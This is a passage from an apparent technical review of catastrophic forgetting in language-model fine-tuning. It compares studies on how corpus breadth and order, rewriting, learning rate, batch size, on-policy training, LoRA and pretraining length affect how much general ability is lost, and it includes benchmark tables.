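| 0.0003 | 45 | 46.0 | 52 | 62 | 86 | 64 | 49 | 47 |

News scores were best at a learning rate of about 0.00003, while the general average was best at 0.0003, ten times higher. That was the highest rate tested, so the true optimum for the average could be higher. For recent news alone, 0.0001 was as good as 0.00003, which would narrow the gap to a factor of three.

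Nearly all of the rise in Gemma's average comes from BoolQ, SciQ and ARC-Easy, so it doesn't show that a high learning rate is good for general ability. The BoolQ score rose from 38% to 62%, exactly as it would if the model switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". Gemma's starting score of 43% on SciQ is suspiciously low, since the other two models of about this size scored 92% and 96%. Gemma probably had trouble with the test format and learned to handle it. Its scores fell by five points on HellaSwag and eight on arithmetic.

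### Wikipedia and research papers in two orders

If reintroducing old material during training protects a model, the order of the new text should matter too. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, using M2D2, a corpus sorted by subject. They trained four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 159 domains from Wikipedia and research papers, with one pass over each. They compared a random order with one that placed similar domains next to each other, which meant training on the Wikipedia domains before the papers.

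The table gives perplexity on unseen text, averaged over the domains. "Latest domain" means the researchers tested the model on each domain immediately after training it on that domain.

| Model | Starting model | Latest domain, similar order | Latest domain, random order | All domains at the end, similar order | All domains at the end, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 27.90 | 19.46 | 21.04 | 27.52 | 22.47 |
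| GPT-2 medium | 21.54 | 16.58 | 16.84 | 20.11 | 19.01 |
| GPT-2 large | 18.89 | 14.33 | 15.13 | 18.68 | 17.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.36 | 12.28 | 13.89 | 15.29 | 15.24 |

Models trained in similar order learned the latest domain better but kept less of what they had learned earlier. With this order, the small model's perplexity on the latest domain averaged 19.46, but by the end its average over all domains was back to 27.52, almost where it had started. With random order, it kept most of the improvement. The advantage of random order was much smaller for the largest model.

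Distance between subjects explains much of this. When the domains were ordered by similarity, training continued to improve predictions on domains from up to about 30 steps earlier, which were still closely related to the current text. Predictions on earlier domains got notably worse when the models moved from Wikipedia to research papers. When the order was random, related subjects kept recurring, so the models kept training on them even though no page was repeated.

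These results suggest that a varied corpus can preserve earlier learning even if it contains none of the old documents. They measure only perplexity, so they are weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Training on familiar text can also do harm. *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs* (2024) trained OLMo-1B on a group of Wikipedia pages about human activities, and the model's predictions of some tokens in those same pages became far worse.

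### Small document sets in many versions

Someone with only a few documents can't choose a broad corpus, but can have a language model rewrite the documents in different ways. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues did this with 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025). They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the originals and on 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds of rewriting. Training lasted two epochs at a peak learning rate of 0.00005.

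Training on the original articles alone taught the model little. More rewritten versions of the articles generally led to better answers about the news, especially when the prompts asked for different styles, such as a simple version, a terse version and a list of questions with answers. Plain paraphrases helped less. Training on synthetic instructions made from the articles was barely better than training on the originals.

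The researchers also measured average accuracy on seven control tasks, including HellaSwag, BoolQ and both sets of ARC questions. A small amount of training raised it above the starting model's level with every training method. Accuracy then tended to fall as the number of variants grew, although it went up and down without a clear trend in the paraphrase runs. Among the training methods, synthetic instructions caused the largest drop. Accuracy fell even further when the researchers put retrieved news articles in front of the unrelated control questions.

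The early rise may reflect how the tests were scored, and probably does not mean that training on 117 news articles improved the model's common sense. The tests compared the probabilities of the answer options, and Abonizio and colleagues suspect that this scoring favours models without instruction training. A little training on plain text may have moved the chat model back towards predicting text in general, which would raise its scores. If so, the early gain could also have hidden some forgetting.

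Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, took rewriting much further, using seven fixed prompts to generate things like key concepts, a case study, a teacher's explanation and a discussion between two readers. In one experiment, they had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 200 short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and then trained the same model on the results. With 22 million tokens of rewritten text, its accuracy on questions about the passages, without the passages in the prompt, rose from 31% to 88%.

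The researchers checked general ability after a run with 11 million tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes two other rewriting methods, SEAL and Active Reading. OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to.

| After 11 million tokens from SQuAD | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
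| Starting model | 71.9 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| SEAL | 70.3 | 55.7 | 45.0 | 71.7 | 60.7 |
| Active Reading | 70.3 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| SPA | 70.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 61.1 |

The average for SPA hardly changed, but it includes a gain of nearly four points on ARC-Challenge and a loss of 1.4 points on MMLU. The MMLU loss is unlikely to be noise because the benchmark has so many questions, but it is small for a model that had learned so much about the passages.

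A second experiment used 265 long passages from QuALITY, another reading test. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote them into 455 million tokens, and Llama-3-8B trained on the result. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 39% to 57%. The losses in general ability were much larger than in the first experiment, including with EntiGraph, a method that generates text about how the people and things in a document are related.

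| After 455 million tokens from QuALITY | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.3 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| EntiGraph | 55.8 | 48.9 | 43.6 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| Active Reading | 55.7 | 50.1 | 43.0 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| SPA | 56.0 | 48.9 | 44.2 | 68.2 | 54.3 |

The obvious explanation is that the second run used 41 times as much text. Heavier repetition of the source material is less likely, because both runs repeated it to a similar degree. The 200 SQuAD passages contain about 30,000 tokens and the QuALITY passages about 1.3 million, so the rewritten text was roughly 370 times as long as the originals in the first run and 350 times in the second. Both runs went through the rewritten text twice.

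But the two runs also had different starting models, source texts and rewriting models, and any of these could have contributed. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen on as many as 120 million tokens of rewritten SQuAD passages. That run would have been a better test of whether more training causes more forgetting, but they report no general scores for it. They left out general text so that they could compare the rewriting methods on equal terms.

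### Medical text in German

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002. The corpus is narrow in subject but very large, and contains 7.3 million web documents. The researchers then interpolated between the weights of each trained model and its starting model to preserve the starting model's ability to follow instructions.

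They report no catastrophic forgetting on five general tests in German. The table gives the scores on two of these tests and the average of all five, in per cent. Each cell lists the scores of the starting model, the trained model before merging and the merged model, in that order. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | MMMLU | Average of five tests |
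|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3 / 0.1 / 3.9 | 35.7 / 34.7 / 37.0 | 26.4 / 26.0 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 / 24.7 / 32.7 | 49.1 / 49.2 / 49.5 | 41.2 / 40.1 / 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.5 / 40.7 / 45.5 | 57.1 / 57.5 / 58.4 | 50.2 / 49.6 / 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 / 62.8 / 65.7 | 65.5 / 66.7 / 67.2 | 58.9 / 62.3 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 / 5.1 / 18.2 | 40.1 / 37.2 / 40.5 | 30.3 / 29.8 / 33.2 |
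| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 / 32.3 / 47.5 | 51.2 / 52.1 / 53.4 | 45.0 / 45.2 / 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 / 57.9 / 72.2 | 64.1 / 65.9 / 66.0 | 60.3 / 59.7 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 / 72.0 / 76.2 | 70.0 / 70.8 / 71.0 | 66.1 / 66.5 / 67.1 |

(The paper prints a starting average of 41.8% for Qwen2.5 3B, but the five scores it lists average 50.2%.)

The claim holds for the averages of the merged models. Before merging, GSM8K scores had fallen for seven of the eight models, including a 13-point drop for Qwen3 4B, while their MMMLU scores had mostly risen slightly. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, whereas the other tests only require choosing from fixed options. Training may therefore have damaged the models' ability to produce an answer more than their knowledge, but it could equally have damaged their mathematical reasoning.

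The choice of language also makes a good result more likely, because training on billions of tokens of German should improve a model's German. That improvement could raise its scores on all five tests and offset other losses. The tests do not measure whether the models got worse in English.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found low to moderate forgetting in models that Alibaba had specialised in code and mathematics by training them on large corpora. Forgetting was lower in larger models, and higher in the mathematics models than in the code models.

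### Possible reasons for the contrast

The table compares these experiments with the Trento study. "Probabilities" means that the testers compared the probabilities of the answer options. Öncel and colleagues do not describe in detail how they scored the general tests, but comparing probabilities is the usual method for models without instruction training.

| Study | Corpus size | Breadth | Repetition | Learning rate | Scoring | General result |
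|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trento | 9,171 pages | Wikipedia pages about 100 names | Ten identical passes | 0.00001 or 0.0001 | Letter in the reply | Large early losses |
| Öncel and colleagues | 6 or 40 billion tokens | Educational web pages | Usually one pass, with many old pages | Mostly 0.000001 to 0.00003 | Probabilities | Average unchanged |
| Abonizio and colleagues | 117 articles and their variants | World news | Up to 40 rounds of rewriting, two passes | 0.00005 | Probabilities | Rise, then fall |
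| Tang and colleagues, SQuAD | 11 million tokens | 200 Wikipedia passages | Rewritten to 370 times the length, two passes | 0.00004 to 0.00007 | Probabilities | MMLU down 1.4 points |
| Tang and colleagues, QuALITY | 455 million tokens | 265 long passages | Rewritten to 350 times the length, two passes | 0.00003 | Probabilities | MMLU down 6.2 points |
| Doll and colleagues | 9.5 billion tokens | German medical web pages | One pass | 0.00002 | Probabilities, but written answers for GSM8K | No average loss after merging |

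Differences in scoring could explain much of the contrast. The drift towards plain text that may have raised the control scores of Abonizio and colleagues would have lowered scores in the Trento study, where the scoring program looked for a letter. The models used by Öncel and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues had no instruction training, so they had less to lose from such a drift. But the six-point MMLU loss after training on QuALITY appeared in a model without instruction training that was scored by probabilities, so scoring can't explain every loss.

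A narrow corpus doesn't always cause large losses either. The 200 SQuAD passages cover far less material than the Trento pages, yet Qwen lost little on MMLU. Tang and colleagues trained it on many different wordings of each fact, whereas the Trento models were trained on identical pages ten times. Varied wording may be less harmful than exact repetition, but the models and training setups also differed.

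Exact repetition did little harm when the corpus was broad. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma for about seven epochs on the 6 billion tokens, and its general average was the same as after one, although arithmetic fell by another three points. They also trained Gemma with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001, the same as in the Trento Llama runs, and its HellaSwag score stayed at 54%. So neither seven passes nor that learning rate always causes a broad decline. Gemma is a poor model for testing this, though, because it started near chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so its scores there could not fall much.

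These Gemma runs come closest to changing one thing at a time, but they all used the same broad corpus. None of the studies trained the same model separately on a small, narrow corpus and on a broad one while keeping the number of tokens, number of passes, learning rate and scoring the same. A direct test would replace the 9,171 Wikipedia pages with an equal amount of text from randomly chosen web pages and leave the rest of the Trento experiment unchanged.

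## How learning rate and batch size change what is lost

Öncel and colleagues trained most of their models at a hundredth of the learning rate that the Trento researchers used for Llama, which could explain part of why their results differ. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested the effect of learning rate directly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, by fine-tuning the same model on the same data at many learning rates and batch sizes. They found that runs with almost the same score on a new task could differ greatly in how much the model forgot.

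### Twenty-one settings on three tasks

The researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three tasks, one at a time:

- Science consists of four-option chemistry questions, with 2,674 training examples.
- Tool use requires the model to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs, with 4,046 training examples.
- The bar exam task consists of multiple-choice questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a US law test, with 1,501 training examples.

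They tried seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, giving 21 settings per task. They ran each setting with three random seeds, training for two epochs each time.

To measure forgetting, they averaged scores across nine categories of ability the model had before fine-tuning. Four are multiple-choice: MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. The other five require a written reply: code, competition mathematics (MATH), instructions about the form of an answer (IFEval), and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

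### One more correct answer

The clearest comparison is between two tool-use runs, which the researchers scored on six of the older tests. Scores are in per cent.

| | Tool use | Average of six tests | IFEval | Code | TruthfulQA | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 47.9 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 71.6 | 61.1 |
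| Rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 70.5 | 58.3 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who compared the runs only on tool use would have picked the more damaging one.

This also shows the limits of the straight line between learning and forgetting that Kalajdzievski found, since those runs never varied the learning rate.

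The gentler run took more steps, about 506 compared with 126, because it used a batch size of 16 rather than 64 over two epochs of 4,046 examples. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move at most about 506 × 0.00001 = 0.0051 in the gentler run and 126 × 0.00005 = 0.0063 in the other. These limits are close, although the actual distances could differ more. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved and how the training loss fell, and neither measure noticeably separated the settings that caused severe forgetting from those that did not.

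When the learning rate was too low to cause severe forgetting, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger sizes on the new task without extra forgetting. The researchers attribute this to the greater number of training steps with smaller batches. They tested nothing smaller than 16, so the result may not extend to the batches of two in the Trento study.

### Choosing between two checkpoints

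Let G be the gain on the new task and D the average drop in the old abilities, both in percentage points. Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing a setting:

- Choose the highest value of G − D.
- Choose the highest G among settings where D is no larger than a fixed budget ε.

On the science task, one setting gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while the setting with the best science score gained 36.8 and lost 8.5. The first rule selects the gentler setting because its G − D is 33.2, compared with 28.3 for the other. A budget of two points also selects the gentler setting, but a budget of ten points would select the other, because both losses fall within it and only the gain then matters. Both rules account for forgetting, which the Trento researchers did not do when they chose learning rates by perplexity.

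Subtracting an average drop can hide a large loss in one ability. For the bar exam, the first rule selected a setting with a gain of 23.3 points and an average drop of 9.9, but MATH fell by 19 points and IFEval by 23. A budget of two or even three points for the drop avoids this, but the best setting within it gained only 7.3 points. Low learning rates therefore did not remove the conflict between task gains and general abilities on every task.

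At a low learning rate, a third epoch on the science task slightly improved the new skill and caused little further forgetting, but the model still did not match the best two-epoch runs at higher rates. Shorter training would not have prevented severe forgetting at the damaging settings, because it began early in the run.

The researchers repeated the sweep on Qwen2.5-14B with similar results. The settings with the highest G − D raised science scores from 43.0% to 69.5% and tool-use scores from 61.9% to 69.4%, with average losses of 1.3 and 1.6 points. Fine-tuning for the bar exam again caused larger losses, including about 20 points on MATH. High learning rates still caused severe forgetting in this larger model.

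### Written answers suffer most

At the highest learning rate, scores on the tests that need a written reply fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method. Scores on the tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. The same pattern appears in the bar exam run described above:

| Test | Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed options | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| HellaSwag | Fixed options | 62.0% | 60.9% |
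| WinoGrande | Fixed options | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fixed options | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| IFEval | Written | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| Code | Written | 60.1% | 45.4% |
| MATH | Written | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Written | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| WildGuardTest | Written | 77.2% | 65.2% |

This model lost almost nothing on MMLU and HellaSwag, so checking only those two tests would have missed its forgetting. TruthfulQA is an exception among the fixed-option tests, with a loss of nearly nine points.

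Joshi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to produce a suitable reply more than its knowledge, but they did not test the same ability in both forms. A result in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports their suspicion. After SFT on facts about invented authors, the average length of Qwen3-4B's replies on IFEval fell from 1,066 tokens to 422. A model that has learned to give short answers will often fail to follow an instruction to write several paragraphs, even if it can still interpret the instruction correctly.

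The same kind of damage may have lowered the Trento scores, which also depended on written replies.

### Cheaper ways to tune

Testing nine abilities at 21 settings is expensive, and Joshi and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the cost.

One option is to test fewer abilities. Scores on most of the old tests rose and fell together across settings, so the researchers looked for sets of three tests that would lead to the same choice of settings as all nine. Of the 84 possible sets, 23 did so on the science task. They picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest from these, and this set also led to the same choices as all nine on tool use and the bar exam.

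The other option is to try fewer settings. The first run uses the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate in the range. If the average drop exceeds two points, the next run uses the middle of the lower rates, and otherwise the middle of the higher ones. Searching seven rates this way takes three runs, and a fourth checks whether a larger batch helps.

These four runs found the best of the 21 settings for science and tool use. On the bar exam, the chosen setting's G − D was 2.7 points below that of the best setting, which lost 9.9 points of old ability. The search is designed to avoid settings that lose this much.

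### Training on the model's own answers

Two earlier papers argued instead that SFT causes forgetting because the training answers come from a source other than the model. On-policy training uses answers the current model has just written. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable.

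In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that reinforcement learning and SFT could each achieve. Reinforcement learning improved the new skills with almost no loss on six tests of earlier abilities, while SFT reached similar scores on the new skills only with substantial forgetting.

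Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with 0.6 going to wrong answers. If reinforcement learning rewards both right answers equally, the ideal result keeps their ratio and gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. If the SFT data always uses B, training pushes B's probability towards 1. Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones would be ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 with reinforcement learning and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with SFT.

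Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from KL divergence measured only on the new task. They used the starting model's probabilities as the reference, as in the first section's definition. In a small image classifier, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

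They also trained the image classifier by SFT on correct labels chosen to keep KL divergence as low as possible. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on the distance from the starting model, and that on-policy training is one way to keep that distance small.

The success of the Trento researchers' KL penalty towards the starting model fits this idea.

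*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on Llama and Qwen models. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tests, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, but answers written only once, by the starting model, were not enough to prevent forgetting.

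The two groups agree about on-policy data but not about KL divergence, which Chen and colleagues found was not always linked to forgetting. In one of their comparisons, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

### What the new sweep overturns

Joshi and colleagues reran four of these comparisons. They took the original SFT settings from the released code, which used a batch size of 128 and learning rates of 0.00005 for the 8B model and 0.0001 for the 1B model. The gentler settings used batch sizes of 16 or 32 and learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.00002. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tests, both in points.

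| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared even though the training answers still came from another model, so the severe losses were not inevitable with SFT. On MMLU, the gentler settings also led to more learning.

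On-policy training still has some advantages. GRPO preserved old abilities better in both 1B comparisons, and the researchers ran it at only one setting per comparison, so tuning might have improved it further. Their main sweep compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. The model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy that is given the correct answer guides the model's choice of each token.

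SDFT worked across a wider range of learning rates than SFT. When forgetting was limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for SFT, but the two methods were nearly equal on science and tool use. SDFT still forgot badly at high learning rates, and it took about 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT.

Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, so their results do little to test the claim about it. If the gentler runs stayed closer to the starting model's outputs, they would support that claim. Joshi and colleagues also did not rerun the mathematics experiment in *RL's Razor*, where SFT did worst. Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation for that result, because Shenfeld and colleagues had compared many settings of both methods.

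### Low rates on medical calculations

The benefit of low learning rates was already known. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 10,100 medical calculations with worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on these calculations, then the average score on general tests, both in per cent. For their main results, the general tests were IFEval, school mathematics and code, which all require a written reply.

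| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 |

On average, the higher rate raised the medical task score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Yet the lowest rate in the sweep by Joshi and colleagues was 0.000005, and their gentle tool-use run used 0.00001. No single learning rate is safe for every model and dataset.

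One likely influence is how surprising the training answers are. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to classify shopping results with only a label as the answer, 0.000005 worked about as well as 0.000001. With written reasoning in the answers, the lower rate was better. Their theory, which relies on simplifying assumptions, puts the largest safe step in proportion to

δ / √s

where δ is the acceptable loss on old data and s is the average number of tokens per example to which the model gives a low probability. Four times as many surprising tokens would halve the safe step.

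They also tested a method that gives surprising tokens less weight in the loss. At the higher rate, it raised the general average from 38% to 50%, but ordinary SFT at the lower rate gave 69% and nearly the same medical score.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Reducing the weight of surprising tokens is a poor option when those tokens are the new facts. Prashant and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary loss and change the learning rate during training. Their method, FINCH, sets the rate at step i to

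ηᵢ = min(η_base / √(L̄ᵢ + ε), η_max)

L̄ᵢ is a running average of recent training losses, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and η_max is 0.00005. With η_base at 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 0.000005, a loss of 1 gives 0.00001, and a loss of 0.04 gives the maximum. The usual schedule does roughly the opposite, lowering the rate during training after a short warm-up.

The reasoning has two parts. In one step of plain gradient descent, the change in the log-probability of an old answer is at most about the learning rate times the size of the gradient, multiplied by a constant. The size of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss on the current batch. So, when steps are small,

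increase in old loss ≤ C × η × √L

Making η proportional to 1/√L keeps this limit the same at every step. However, the limit may be far above the actual forgetting, and the proof does not cover AdamW, the version of Adam used in the experiments. The evidence for FINCH therefore comes from its experimental results.

The researchers tested it on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician (a language with little training data), and material about 200 invented authors. The table gives the score on the new task, then the average change on four general tests. The Galician scores show how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's language to the starting model's, adjusted for ties.

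| Model and task | Ordinary SFT | SFT at a low rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, authors | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, authors | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
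| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

The paper reports a 93% reduction in forgetting. By the same calculation, SFT at a low rate achieved 92%, so FINCH's advantage over this is that its models still learned the new task. This matters most for the invented-authors task, where the low rate reduced scores by 14 to 18 points. That task is the closest of the three to teaching a model facts from Wikipedia.

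The comparison somewhat favors FINCH. The researchers chose the ordinary SFT runs by new-task score alone, the practice Joshi and colleagues warn against, and chose the low-rate runs to keep average forgetting below two points. Settings between these extremes might have done nearly as well as FINCH, but the paper does not report them. The chemistry differences are also uncertain, because every score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests the test had only 120 questions.

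Low learning rates and short runs can be the wrong choice when the training data are long worked solutions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 long mathematical solutions. Scores on several unrelated tests fell early and then recovered. After eight epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, Qwen3-14B-Base had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on code and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Broad losses appeared only when the researchers doubled the rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs. The solutions probably taught habits that help with many tasks, such as checking one's work. Wikipedia articles don't demonstrate these habits, so continued pretraining on them is less likely to produce the same recovery.

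### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Differences in learning rate also help explain why researchers disagree about LoRA. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Some later experiments had the same result. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final accuracy over the tasks was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so the LoRA models must have learned the tasks much less well in the first place.

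*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces Biderman's result that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both use the learning rate that is best for the new task. When lower rates were also allowed, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less than the LoRA model. LoRA forgot less in the first comparison because full fine-tuning at its best rate for learning is a more aggressive setting. These experiments used the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which reduces forgetting according to the paper's title, so full fine-tuning may not have this advantage with other optimisers.

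Another way to compare full fine-tuning and LoRA fairly is to match how much the models learn. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using plain gradient descent. Both methods taught the model the right answers to 168 MMLU questions it had got wrong. Full fine-tuning made it forget 21.4% of the questions it had known, and LoRA 20.1%. On medical questions, the model forgot slightly more with LoRA (50.4%) than with full fine-tuning (46.5%).

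Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task. LoRA forgot less than ordinary SFT in all six of their comparisons and learned about as much in four. On the invented authors, however, it still lost 5 to 7 points of general ability, far more than FINCH did.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can also mislead, because LoRA usually needs a higher one. Lin and colleagues trained both at 0.000001, and LoRA scored only 18% on the medical calculations, while full fine-tuning scored 53%. A model that has barely learned the new task is poor evidence about forgetting. One of their LoRA models had the same general score, 12.4%, at both learning rates, which looks more like a fault in testing than forgetting.

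A high enough learning rate can remove LoRA's advantage. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with other methods that train few weights. LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of 12 settings. In one of the others it caused the most, after the researchers had chosen an unusually high learning rate because it gave the best score on the new task. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, while Öncel and colleagues saw little loss with LoRA on broad web text.

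## Fine-tuning OLMo-1B from different stages of its pretraining

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to one starting model than to another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a smaller relative of the OLMo model in the Trento study. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but more than 2% worse on several general benchmarks afterward. They call this catastrophic overtraining, where "overtraining" means too much pretraining rather than too much fine-tuning.

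### Six checkpoints of one model

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from the whole pretraining run. Springer and colleagues used six, the earliest with 41 billion tokens of pretraining and the latest with 3.1 trillion, and fine-tuned each of them on three datasets:

- Anthropic-HH has 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred response.
- TULU is a mixture of instruction data, from which they drew 200,000 examples at random.
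- LLaVA pairs instructions with images, so that the model learns to answer questions about pictures.

For the two text datasets, they tried seven learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002. For each checkpoint, they kept the rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a reference model. They then ran general benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical common sense), with five solved examples in the prompt.

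Before fine-tuning, longer pretraining always gave better scores. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token model. Overall, it did no better than the 1.5-trillion-token model, which had half the pretraining. Scores after fine-tuning on TULU also declined when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on LLaVA, longer pretraining kept improving scores on image questions but lowered PIQA scores.

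These differences are small, and all the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-1B with both text datasets and found the same decline under ordinary fine-tuning. When they included pretraining text in the fine-tuning, performance instead held steady or rose with longer pretraining.

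The choice of learning rate may have made the decline larger. Springer and colleagues chose it based only on how well the model performed the new skill. Joshi and colleagues showed that this method can favour a learning rate that damages the model's general abilities.

### Growing sensitivity to any change

The proposed explanation combines two trends. Longer pretraining lowers the model's loss on general text, but it also makes that loss rise more when the weights change. At first the improvement is larger than the extra damage, and later it is smaller. These invented figures show how a better starting model can end up worse:

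| Pretraining tokens | Loss before fine-tuning | Rise during fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.60 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 2 trillion | 2.50 | 0.09 | 2.59 |
| 3 trillion | 2.46 | 0.18 | 2.64 |

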